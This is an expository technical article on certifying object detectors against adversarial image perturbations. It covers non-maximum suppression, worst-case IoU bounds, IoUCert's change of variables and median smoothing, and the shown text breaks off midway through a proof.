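# Certifying the robustness of object detectors

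## What does it take to certify a detector instead of a classifier?

An object detector is a neural network with post-processing that returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, for the objects in an image. A driver-assistance system can use one to find pedestrians and cars, and a landing system can use one to find the runway. An image classifier only gives the whole image a single label. With either one, someone who knows the network can usually compute a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the output wrong.

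Many defences train the network on such altered images. But withstanding the attacks tested proves little about other attacks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attackers later broke most heuristic defences. A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every input in a stated set, called the perturbation set, or that it holds except with a small stated probability.

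Most of this work concerns classifiers. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first certified defence for object detectors. Six years later, *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) still describes such defences as being at an early stage. Following an image through a detector helps show why it is hard to extend certification from classifiers to detectors.

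### From a street image to a list of boxes

Detectors come in two broad designs. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine them. One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the original YOLO as dividing the image into a grid of typically 7 × 7 cells, with each cell predicting several boxes for objects whose centres fall inside it.

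The network usually outputs values that a formula then converts into box corners. In the designs that matter most for certification, these values are offsets that move and stretch each of a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors. Each candidate box also has class scores and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. Some detectors merge the class and objectness scores. There are far more candidates than objects. For example, a cut-down YOLOv2 used as a test case in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) produces five boxes for each of 13 × 13 cells, or 845 candidates for an image of only 52 × 52 pixels.

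To thin these out, the detector needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b_1,b_2)=\frac{\text{area}(b_1\cap b_2)}{\text{area}(b_1\cup b_2)}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. For example, a pedestrian in a street image might have a ground-truth box, drawn by a human annotator, that is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 4 pixels to the right, shares 36 × 100 = 3,600 square pixels with it. Together the two cover 4,400, so the IoU is 0.82. At 10 pixels of shift the IoU is 0.60, and at 14 pixels it is 0.48. A sideways shift of a third of the box's width lowers the IoU to 0.5, a common threshold for accepting a box as correct.

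Suppose the same image also contains a parked car, and the detector produces the five candidates below (a real detector would produce hundreds or thousands). The pedestrian's true box runs from corner (100, 50) to corner (140, 150).

| Candidate | Label | Objectness score | Corners | IoU with the pedestrian's true box | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pedestrian | 0.90 | (104, 50), (144, 150) | 0.82 | kept |
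| B | pedestrian | 0.85 | (100, 60), (140, 160) | 0.82 | deleted as a duplicate of A |
| C | car | 0.75 | (200, 90), (320, 150) | 0 | kept |
| D | pedestrian | 0.25 | (114, 50), (154, 150) | 0.48 | dropped for its low score |
| E | pedestrian (in fact a lamp post) | 0.20 | (20, 30), (40, 150) | 0 | dropped for its low score |

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the filter that chooses which of these boxes to keep. It first drops every box that scores below a threshold, here 0.3, which removes D and E. It then outputs the highest-scoring remaining box, A, and deletes every other box whose IoU with A exceeds a second threshold, here 0.4. This removes B, whose IoU with A is 0.68. NMS repeats this step on what is left, outputs C, and stops, so the final list is A and C.

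Different papers choose different values for the two thresholds. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for driving systems, uses the 0.3 and 0.4 of the example and calls them common settings. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.15 and 0.5 for a runway detector. Some recent detectors don't use the NMS filter at all. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains its network to give one box per object, as YOLOv10 and the transformer-based DETR family also do, but notes that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS. Removing the filter may make these newer designs easier to certify, but many of them have other components that are hard to verify. *IoUCert* lists attention layers and anchor-free prediction heads among the components that are still very challenging for current verifiers.

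### Precision, recall and average precision

A classifier's accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly. Evaluators can't compute a similar figure for a detector because nobody labels the regions that contain no objects, so they can't count how often the detector was right to report nothing. They instead count true positives (TP), which are output boxes with the right label and enough IoU with a ground-truth box; false positives (FP), which are output boxes that match no ground-truth box; and false negatives (FN), which are ground-truth boxes that no output box matches. Precision is the share of output boxes that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP/(TP + FN).

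Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians and the detector, at a strict score threshold, outputs eight boxes, six of them right. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. At a looser threshold the detector adds four boxes, two of them right, which raises recall to 0.80 and lowers precision to 0.67. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual computation, which first replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at any greater recall, so that the curve has no dips. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. The suffix "@50" means that a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as right, and "@50:95" means an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps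 of 0.05.

### The certificate for a classifier

A classifier $f$ gives each class a score, and its answer is the class with the highest one. Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$. The perturbation set is usually a ball around $x$, meaning all images within distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p<\epsilon\}.$$

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, state the certificate as a condition on margins. The classifier is certifiably robust at $x$ if, for every other label $y'$,

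$$\min_{x'\in B_{p,\epsilon}(x)}\big(f(x')_{y}-f(x')_{y'}\big)>0.$$

In words: wherever in the ball one looks, the true label beats every rival, so the answer never changes.

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance, and the two most common choices are $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. Networks usually take pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so one brightness level of an 8-bit image is 1/255. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to eight levels at once. The $\ell_2$ distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. Cohen and colleagues note that an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, 25 in each of a hundred, or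 8 in each of a thousand.

The same radius therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by eight levels moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12. Chiang and colleagues certify their detectors at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.36, which allows a change of about 92 levels in one value, or about a quarter of a level in every value of an image that size. Instead of using a norm ball, Brückner and colleagues certify against changes of brightness and contrast and against motion blur, which alter the whole image strongly but in only one direction.

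### Two families of proof

Randomized smoothing proves something about a modified model. Take any classifier, make many copies of the image, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and let the classifier vote. The smoothed classifier returns the winner. An attacker who shifts the image by a small distance shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by that distance, and since the old and new clouds mostly overlap, the vote shares can change only by a limited amount, whatever the network inside looks like. Cohen and colleagues prove exactly how much. If the top class has a vote share of at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, the smoothed answer is constant within the $\ell_2$ radius

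$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is 0.32. At 99% to 1% it is 0.58. The method scaled to large networks from the start: on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their best smoothed classifier at radius 0.5 was certifiably right on 49% of images, and it was right on 67% when nobody attacked. Nobody can compute the true vote shares of a neural network, so one estimates them from samples, and the resulting certificate carries a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

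Bound propagation certifies the original network by computing, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every number inside it, starting from the range of values each pixel may take. Suppose a neuron computes $2a-3b+1$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output then lies between 1.2 (the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$) and 1.9 (the highest $a$ with the lowest $b$). The next layer takes such intervals as its inputs, and so on to the last layer. The certificate holds if the lower limit on the true label's score exceeds the upper limit on every other score. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, according to *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues.

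Plain intervals don't capture how values depend on each other. If two neurons both copy the same value between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this slack can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Tighter methods carry linear expressions forward instead of intervals. Where the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, a strategy called branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the two techniques, won that year's annual contest. Bound propagation involves no sampling, so its proofs are deterministic. However, Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, while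 the deployed software rounds at every step, so a case extremely close to the boundary can fall on either side.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input when the perturbation set contains a counterexample, and complete if it refuses to certify only when a counterexample exists. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, because it can refuse either when there is a counterexample or when its bounds are too loose, and one cannot tell which. Randomized smoothing is sound up to its stated error probability. It is also incomplete, because its radius formula uses only the vote shares and must allow for the worst network that could have produced them. Branch and bound can be complete, given enough time. Li and colleagues record that complete verification is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the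 size of the network. In practice verifiers have a time limit, and the one that Brückner and colleagues built can return robust, non-robust or unknown.

### Where the classifier certificate stops working

The certificates so far guarantee that the top class's score stays above the runner-up's, even if both scores change with the image. A box coordinate has no runner-up to compare against, and almost any change to the image moves the edge of a box by some fraction of a pixel. A certificate for a detector therefore can't guarantee that the output stays the same, and has to specify how much change is acceptable. Voting fails for the same reason. If we run a detector on 2,000 noisy copies of the street image, the pedestrian's left edge may take 2,000 slightly different values, with none close to a majority. Chiang and colleagues use the median of the outputs instead of the average because, as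 they show, the guarantee for an average is weak when the output can range widely.

The list of boxes also has no fixed length or order, which makes certification harder. In one noisy copy of the image, the pedestrian is listed first and the car second. In another, the car comes first, and in a third, the pedestrian is missing and the car is the only entry. So before bounding "the left edge of box 1", we have to decide which boxes in different lists count as the same box.

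One way round this is to certify the raw candidates, which do have fixed places. Candidate number 412 comes from the same cell and the same anchor whatever the image. The YOLO test case in the verification contest sets its properties on the network's raw output in this way, but Brückner and colleagues object that such properties concern particular anchors and classes and not the detector as a whole. The street image supports their objection, because certifying one candidate there is neither enough nor necessary to keep the final output good. If a perturbation leaves candidate A unchanged but raises the score of candidate D from 0.25 to 0.95, D now comes first. NMS then deletes A and B, which overlap D with IoUs of 0.60 and 0.41, and the final list shows the pedestrian with a box whose IoU with the truth is only 0.48. A certificate for A would still be valid, but it would not prevent this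 result. If a perturbation instead removes A by lowering its score, B survives in its place with the same IoU of 0.82, and the output is as good as before.

The example also shows that post-processing makes the list of boxes change in jumps, even though the network's raw numbers change continuously with the image. A box with a score of 0.31 is in the list, but it drops out if its score falls by 0.02. In bound propagation, these jumps become comparisons that the bounds can't decide. Brückner and colleagues describe one box whose score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another whose score lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Either box could have the higher score, so the proof has to cover both cases. With hundreds of candidates, the number of possible NMS outcomes grows quickly.

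### Four kinds of error

A classifier can be wrong only by giving the wrong label, but a detector can be wrong in several ways on the same image, and a certificate against one kind of error need not protect against the others. Let $g$ be a ground-truth box with label $c$, and let $t$ be the minimum IoU with $g$ at which a predicted box counts as close enough.

- A vanished object: no output box responds to the object at all. The pedestrian is there and the list has nothing for them.
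- A displaced box: an output box with label $c$ responds to the object, but its IoU with $g$ is below $t$.
- A wrong label: an output box has an IoU of at least $t$ with $g$, but its label is not $c$.
- An invented object: an output box corresponds to no object. The lamp post comes out as a pedestrian.

Attackers pursue these errors separately. Lébé and colleagues test their detector with a family of attacks whose variants go by the names vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling, which correspond to the first, the last and the third entry above. For displacement, Brückner and colleagues show a runway image on which a YOLOv3 detector's box has an IoU of 0.89 with the truth, and a perturbed version on which the IoU is 0.11. (Attacks can also make a detector slower, which is a real problem but lies outside any property of the output list.)

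The distinction between a vanished object and a displaced box is partly a convention, since a box that has moved far enough no longer corresponds to any object. AP counts a displaced box as one false positive and one false negative, and it counts a wrong label the same way, so you can't tell from a fall in AP under attack which error occurred. The difference matters for a braking system, because a pedestrian box that is 14 pixels off is a much smaller problem than failing to detect the pedestrian.

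### The basic detection property

In its simplest form, then, a certificate for a detector has to establish the following. Write $D(x')$ for the final list that the detector returns for image $x'$, after thresholding and NMS. For an object with ground-truth box $g$ and label $c$,

$$\text{for every } x'\in B_{p,\epsilon}(x)\text{ there is a box } b\in D(x')\text{ with label } c \text{ and } \mathrm{IoU}(b,g)\ge t.$$

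Because "for every" comes before "there is", a different candidate may satisfy the condition for each perturbed image in the ball. A certificate for a single candidate does not allow this. The IoU threshold provides the tolerance that real-valued coordinates need. Since the ball contains $x$ itself, a detector that misses the pedestrian in the unperturbed image cannot be certified, even if it makes the same mistake throughout the ball.

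Where the property holds, no allowed perturbation can make the object vanish or leave it with only a displaced or mislabelled box, but the detector may still output extra boxes. A useless detector that filled every image with boxes of every size and label would satisfy the property everywhere, so such a certificate also needs a limit on the number of boxes. Chiang and colleagues bound that number when they compute a certified precision. Brückner and colleagues build the limit into the property by counting the detector as correct only if it returns exactly one box, with the right class, a sufficient class score and a sufficient IoU. This also rules out boxes around nonexistent objects, but it makes sense only for images that contain a single object.

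With several objects, one can require the basic property for each ground-truth box, but a detector can meet this requirement and still report too few objects. If two pedestrians of equal size stand side by side so that their ground-truth boxes touch along one side, a single box around both has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each. At $t$ = 0.5, that box satisfies the property for both pedestrians, even though the detector has reported only one person.

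## If a box's corners can shift, how low can its overlap fall?

The basic property concerns IoU, but methods that analyse a detector under attack usually give a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of a predicted box. Median smoothing and bound propagation can both produce such limits. Among all the boxes that respect the limits, we then have to find the one with the lowest IoU with the ground-truth box. If this worst-case IoU is at least $t$, no perturbation in the set can push the predicted box's IoU below the threshold.

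Let $b=(z_0,z_1,z_2,z_3)$ be the left, top, right and bottom edges of the predicted box, and $g=(g_0,g_1,g_2,g_3)$ those of the ground-truth box. Each $z_i$ can lie anywhere between a lower limit $\underline z_i$ and an upper limit $\overline z_i$, while $g$ stays fixed. *Verification for Object Detection* (Noémie Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that $g$ is fixed. This assumption suits noise and changes of brightness, which leave an object where it was in the image, but not camera movement. (Noémie Cohen is not the Cohen of the randomized smoothing theorem.)

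### Why sixteen boxes are enough

As a function of four coordinates, IoU is not convex, concave or piecewise linear, so standard verifiers don't handle it well. It behaves much more simply when only one edge moves. Suppose the ground-truth box is (0, 0, 10, 10) and the predicted box matches it on three sides. The IoU is 1 when the predicted left edge is at 0, its true position, and falls as the edge moves either way. It is 100/110, or 0.91, at −1 and 0.83 at −2, and it is 0.90 at 1 and 0.80 at 2.

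This holds for any pair of overlapping boxes. Suppose first that the predicted left edge lies to the left of the ground-truth box. Moving it right removes area outside the intersection, so the union shrinks, the intersection stays the same, and the IoU rises.

The other case takes a little algebra, because moving the edge outwards can add to both areas. Let the predicted box have width $W$ and height $H$, let its intersection with the ground truth have width $w$ and height $h$, and let $A$ be the area of the ground-truth box. If the left edge is too far right and we move it left by a small distance $\delta$, the intersection gains $h\delta$ and the union gains $(H-h)\delta$. The IoU rises if

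$$h\,(WH+A-wh) > wh\,(H-h),$$

which simplifies to $WH+A>wH$. Since $w$ can't exceed $W$, this is always true. The same reasoning covers the other three edges. If the two boxes don't overlap at all, the IoU is 0 and small movements don't change it, which does no harm to the argument.

When one edge of a box moves and the other three stay fixed, the IoU rises to a peak and then falls, so its lowest value over that edge's range is at one of the two ends. We can therefore start from any box within the limits and move its left edge to whichever limit gives the lower IoU, then do the same with the top, right and bottom edges. No move raises the IoU, and the final box has every edge at one of its limits. Two choices for each of four edges make 16 boxes, so checking those 16 gives the exact minimum. Chiang and colleagues compute the worst-case IoU this way. Cohen and colleagues reach the same result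 through partial derivatives. They also give the highest possible IoU, which needs no search because it occurs when each edge is at its true position or, if the limits rule that out, at the nearer limit.

Now let every coordinate of a prediction for the box (0, 0, 10, 10) be uncertain by 1, so that the left and top edges lie between −1 and 1 and the right and bottom edges between 9 and 11. Along each axis the box can shrink to length 8, grow to length 12, or keep length 10 and shift by 1 in either direction. The 16 boxes then give only six different values:

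| One axis | Other axis | Number of boxes | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shrunk | shrunk | 1 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| shrunk | shifted | 4 | 72 | 108 | 0.67 |
| shifted | shifted | 4 | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| shrunk | grown | 2 | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |
| grown | shifted | 4 | 90 | 130 | 0.69 |
| grown | grown | 1 | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

The worst-case IoU is 0.64, and an implementation has to mix upper and lower coordinate limits to find it. Cohen and colleagues' compact notation for the minimum could be misread as comparing only two boxes, one with all four coordinates at their lower limits and one with all four at their upper limits. Both are shifted boxes with an IoU of 0.68, so an implementation based on that reading would certify an IoU that some allowed boxes don't reach.

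### When the box can collapse

The enumeration assumes that all 16 combinations are valid boxes. If $\underline z_2\le\overline z_0$, the right edge can meet the left edge, giving a box of zero width. Its intersection with any other box has no area, so the worst-case IoU is exactly 0. The same applies to the top and bottom edges. A program should test for this first, because some combinations may have both a negative width and a negative height, which multiply to a positive "area" and give a meaningless IoU.

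Smaller boxes collapse at smaller uncertainties. If every edge of a predicted box is uncertain by $u$ pixels, the box can collapse once $u$ reaches half its width or height. That takes 20 pixels for the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian in the street image, but only 5 for a distant runway 10 pixels wide. The certificate is usually lost at a much smaller $u$. For a square box with 10-pixel sides, predicted exactly right, the worst-case IoU is $(1-u/5)^2$, which drops below 0.5 when $u$ exceeds about 1.46.

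### What plain interval arithmetic loses

There is an easier way to bound the IoU, which Cohen and colleagues use as their baseline. It breaks the formula into additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, minima and maxima, and applies the interval rule for each operation in turn. Suppose the area of the predicted box lies between $\underline a$ and $\overline a$, and the area of the intersection lies between $\underline u$ and $\overline u$. The union is the predicted area plus $A$ minus the intersection. It is therefore at most $\overline a+A-\underline u$ and at least $\underline a+A-\overline u$, and dividing gives

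$$\frac{\underline u}{\overline a+A-\underline u}\;\le\;\mathrm{IoU}\;\le\;\frac{\overline u}{\underline a+A-\overline u},$$

provided that the denominator on the right is positive.

In the example with every edge uncertain by 1, the predicted area lies between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144, and the intersection lies between 64 and 100. Combining these ranges gives a lower bound on IoU of 64/(144 + 100 − 64) = 64/180, or about 0.36, while the true minimum is 0.64. A verifier that needs an IoU of at least 0.5 would prove the property with the exact bound but not with this looser one. The upper bound is 100/64, which is uninformative because IoU can never exceed 1.

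The lower bound is loose because it combines values from two different boxes. A predicted area of 144 requires the largest box, which covers the whole ground-truth box and so has an intersection of 100. An intersection of 64 requires the smallest box. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each quantity and loses the fact that both depend on the same four edges, as in the earlier example of two neurons that copy the same value.

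For a perfectly predicted box of side 10, the plain bound stays above 0.5 only if each edge can move by less than about 0.65, while the exact bound allows 1.46. The plain bound is similarly loose when the prediction is inaccurate. Candidate A in the street image had an IoU of 0.82 with the pedestrian's true box. If each of its edges can move by 4 pixels, the worst-case IoU is 0.62, but the plain bound gives 0.47. In one of the runway experiments by Cohen and colleagues, replacing the plain bound with the exact one raised the share of certified boxes from 25% to 97%. The extra computing time was negligible compared with the time needed to compute the coordinate limits.

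"Exact" here means that no tighter bound can be derived from the four intervals alone. There may still be no perturbed image that produces the worst box, since the network may never move all four edges to their worst positions at once. The bound also applies to only one candidate box, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that this candidate keeps the highest objectness score throughout the perturbation set. Their test networks satisfy this assumption trivially because they output the four coordinates of a single box.

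### Detectors that predict a centre and a size

Treating the four edges as independent gives a particularly loose bound on the overlap for anchor-based detectors such as SSD and YOLO, because their edges are linked. These detectors first convert the offsets into a centre and a size, then compute the edges as the centre minus or plus half the size. Moving the centre right therefore moves the left and right edges right by the same amount, and increasing the width moves them apart by equal amounts.

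Brückner and colleagues give the formulas for the three detectors they verify. Here $o_c$ and $o_w$ are the offsets for the horizontal centre and the width, $p_c$ and $p_w$ are the anchor's centre and width, $k$ is the position of the grid cell, $s$ is the size of a cell in pixels, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are constants, and $\mathrm{sig}(o)=1/(1+e^{-o})$. For the YOLO models, $p_w$ is measured in grid cells.

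| Detector | Horizontal centre | Width |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | $p_c+v_1\,p_w\,o_c$ | $p_w\,e^{v_2 o_w}$ |
| YOLOv2 | $s\,(\mathrm{sig}(o_c)+k)$ | $s\,p_w\,e^{o_w}$ |
| YOLOv3 | $s\,(2\,\mathrm{sig}(o_c)-0.5+k)$ | $s\,p_w\,(2\,\mathrm{sig}(o_w))^2$ |

The vertical formulas have the same form. Each function increases with its offset, so limits on an offset convert exactly to limits on the centre or size. For example, if a YOLOv3 anchor is 20 pixels wide and its width offset lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the box is between 18.1 and 22.1 pixels wide. The widths are always positive, so these boxes can't collapse.

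A verifier loses precision if it then converts these ranges into a separate range for each edge. In this example, the ground-truth box is again (0, 0, 10, 10), and on both axes the predicted centre lies between 4 and 6 and the size between 9 and 11. The left edge is then between 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 and 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and the right edge between 8.5 and 11.5. Checking 16 corner combinations with these limits gives a worst-case IoU of 0.49, from the box that spans 1.5 to 8.5 on both axes. That box has sides of length 7, although the detector can't output a side shorter than 9.

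Using separate ranges for the edges can again reduce the lower bound on IoU to 0. If the size is exactly 10 and the centre lies anywhere between 0 and 10, the left edge can be as high as 5 and the right edge as low as 5. Taken separately, these ranges allow a box of zero width, so the bound is 0, even though every box that the detector can output has an IoU of at least 1/7 with the ground truth.

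### IoUCert's change of variables

IoUCert, the method of Brückner and colleagues, keeps the link between opposite edges. It still searches over edge positions, because the IoU formula is simplest there, but it expresses the limits on centre and size as constraints on pairs of edges. The sum of the left and right edges is twice the centre, and their difference is the width. Writing $\underline c_x,\overline c_x$ for the limits on the horizontal centre and $\underline w,\overline w$ for those on the width, the constraints are

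$$2\underline c_x\le z_0+z_2\le 2\overline c_x,\qquad \underline w\le z_2-z_0\le\overline w,$$

with two more of the same kind for the top and bottom edges. They are linear, even though the formulas that produced the centre and width are not.

In the example, the constraints are 8 ≤ $z_0+z_2$ ≤ 12 and 9 ≤ $z_2-z_0$ ≤ 11. If we plot the left edge against the right edge, the allowed pairs form a tilted rectangle with corners at (−0.5, 8.5), (−1.5, 9.5), (1.5, 10.5) and (0.5, 11.5). The separate edge ranges form an upright square around it, and the rectangle fills four ninths of that square. The impossible pair (1.5, 8.5) is a corner of the square but lies outside the rectangle.

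The worst box that satisfies the constraints has its centre at 4 and size 9 on both axes, so it runs from −0.5 to 8.5. Its intersection with the ground truth has area 8.5 × 8.5 = 72.25, and their union has area 81 + 100 − 72.25 = 108.75, so the IoU is about 0.66. This is above a threshold of 0.5, which proves a property that the separate edge ranges just failed to prove.

To find both the lowest and the highest IoU in general, Brückner and colleagues list 13 candidate pairs for the left and right edges:

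- the four corners of the tilted rectangle;
- the eight points where the rectangle's border lines cross the lines on which one edge has its true position;
- the ground-truth pair itself.

There are also 13 candidate pairs for the top and bottom edges, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 boxes. The algorithm discards those that break a constraint and computes the IoU of the rest. In the example, four of the 13 pairs on each axis break a constraint, which leaves 9 × 9 = 81 boxes.

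The proof rules out every other position. Strictly inside the rectangle, at least one edge is away from its true position, and moving it changes the IoU, so the point can't be an extreme. Along a border line, between the crossing points, the IoU is either constant or strictly rising or falling, so an end of the segment is at least as extreme as anything in between. The crossing points must be checked separately because the IoU has a kink wherever an edge passes its true position, and setting a derivative to zero would miss it. The theorem is stated only for the maximum, but its proof covers any extreme. It also assumes that the boxes overlap. Where they don't, the IoU is 0 and the result still holds.

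The lowest IoU alone needs far fewer boxes. Fix the top and bottom edges. With $W$, $H$, $w$, $h$ and $A$ as before, the condition that the IoU is at least some level $\tau$ becomes

$$(1+\tau)\,h\,w\ge\tau\,(HW+A).$$

The right side is linear in the left and right edges, and for overlapping boxes the shared width $w=\min(z_2,g_2)-\max(z_0,g_0)$ is concave in them, so the pairs of edges that satisfy the condition form a convex set. If all four corners of the tilted rectangle satisfy it, so does every pair inside. Repeating the argument for the other axis leaves 4 × 4 = 16 boxes to check, as in the simpler problem. IoUCert also uses the highest IoU to declare a detector non-robust when even the best allowed box falls below the threshold.

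The change of variables works only if the anchors and grid cells have positive sizes. The paper requires the conversion formulas to be one-to-one, but the constraints as written need them to be increasing, as they are in all three detectors. The printed pseudocode for the search also needs correcting, because it starts the lower bound at 0 and the upper bound at 1, and no IoU value can improve either. A correct implementation swaps these starting values and compares each candidate with both bounds.

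On an SSD runway detector, Brückner and colleagues found that their IoU ranges were more than 50% tighter than those from separate edge limits, though total verification time was similar. The constraints still treat a box's centre as independent of its size, and the horizontal axis as independent of the vertical. If a network shrinks a box only when it also moves the centre to the right, no image in the perturbation set produces the box that gives 0.66. Branch and bound can reduce this slack.

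## How does median smoothing certify a number instead of a label?

The worst-case IoU calculation needs a lower and an upper limit for each edge of a box. Median smoothing provides these limits without using information about the network's layers. Like the voting scheme for classifiers, it runs the model on many noisy copies of the image, but it returns the middle value of the outputs instead of the most common one.

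Let $f$ be a function that takes an image and returns one number, such as the position of the left edge of the pedestrian's box, and let $G$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value. We assume for now that we can always pick out the same edge from the detector's list of boxes.

### Why the average gives a weak certificate

The obvious way to combine the noisy outputs is to average them, which gives the smoothed function $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+G)]$. If $f$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, an earlier result on smoothed classifiers limits how fast $g$ can change. Rescale the average to a number between 0 and 1:

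$$m(x)=\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}.$$

The function $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m(x))$ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving the image by some distance changes the function's value by at most that distance. For a perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$, the bound that Chiang and colleagues derive from this amounts to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m(x))-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\le m(x+\delta)\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m(x))+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

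Multiplying these limits by $u-l$ and adding $l$ gives the limits on the average itself.

Their experiments use noise of $\sigma$ = 0.25 and a perturbation radius of $\epsilon$ = 0.36, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ = 1.44. Suppose the image is 416 pixels wide and the noisy outputs for the left edge follow a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 5. The rescaled average is 200/416 = 0.481, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.481)$ = −0.048. Subtracting and adding 1.44, then applying $\Phi$, gives 0.068 and 0.918, so the certified range for the edge runs from pixel 28 to pixel 382.

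This calculation does not use the standard deviation of 5 pixels. The bound depends only on the average and the range of possible outputs, so it must hold for every function with an average of 200, including one that returns 416 on 48% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. If a flat boundary in the space of images separates those two outputs, a perturbation of size 0.36 can move the average to 382.

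The bound also depends on where the edge lies. For an edge that averages 10, the range is 0 to 123, which is much narrower but still useless. Chiang and colleagues point out that boxes in the middle of the image would get the worst certificates. If the output has no finite limits, the formula gives no bound.

### Percentiles under attack

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with a percentile of the noisy outputs. They define it in two ways:

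$$\underline h_p(x)=\sup\{y:\mathbb{P}[f(x+G)\le y]\le p\},\qquad \overline h_p(x)=\inf\{y:\mathbb{P}[f(x+G)\le y]\ge p\}.$$

At $p$ = 0.5, both definitions give a median. They usually agree, but they differ when the outputs leave a gap at that level. If half of the copies give 100 and half give 300, every number from 100 to 300 is a median, and one definition picks 100 while the other picks 300. A conference reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues objected that the first definition, read as a maximum, fails for a constant function such as $f = 0$, because there is no largest number below 0. The published version uses a supremum, which exists in that case.

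The central lemma says that, for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<\epsilon$,

$$\underline h_{\underline p}(x)\le h_p(x+\delta)\le\overline h_{\overline p}(x),\qquad \underline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),\quad \overline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Both limits are percentiles of the outputs on the unattacked image. For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, so at $\epsilon/\sigma$ = 1.44 the two percentiles are $\Phi(-1.44)$ = 7.5% and $\Phi(1.44)$ = 92.5%. No attack within the radius can move the median outside these limits. For the left edge in the example, the limits are 200 ± 1.44 × 5, or 192.8 and 207.2.

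The same example at four radii, with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.25:

| Radius $\epsilon$ | Percentiles | Certified range of the median | Certified range of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 198 to 202 | 136 to 265 |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 195 to 205 | 61 to 345 |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 193 to 207 | 28 to 382 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 190 to 210 | 8 to 405 |

### The proof

The proof turns a question about a number into a yes-or-no question. The Lipschitz result is strong for yes-or-no questions because the output ranges only from 0 to 1. The proof for the upper limit is as follows.

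1. Fix the threshold $\Lambda=\overline h_{\overline p}(x)$, which is 207.2 in the example. It stays at this value for the rest of the argument, even when the image changes.
2. Consider the indicator function that equals 1 if $f$ returns at most $\Lambda$ and 0 otherwise. Its average under noise is a probability, $E(x')=\mathbb{P}[f(x'+G)\le\Lambda]$.
3. This is a mean-smoothed function with outputs between 0 and 1, so $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(E(x'))$ is 1-Lipschitz. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ therefore lowers $\Phi^{-1}(E)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, which is less than $\epsilon/\sigma$.
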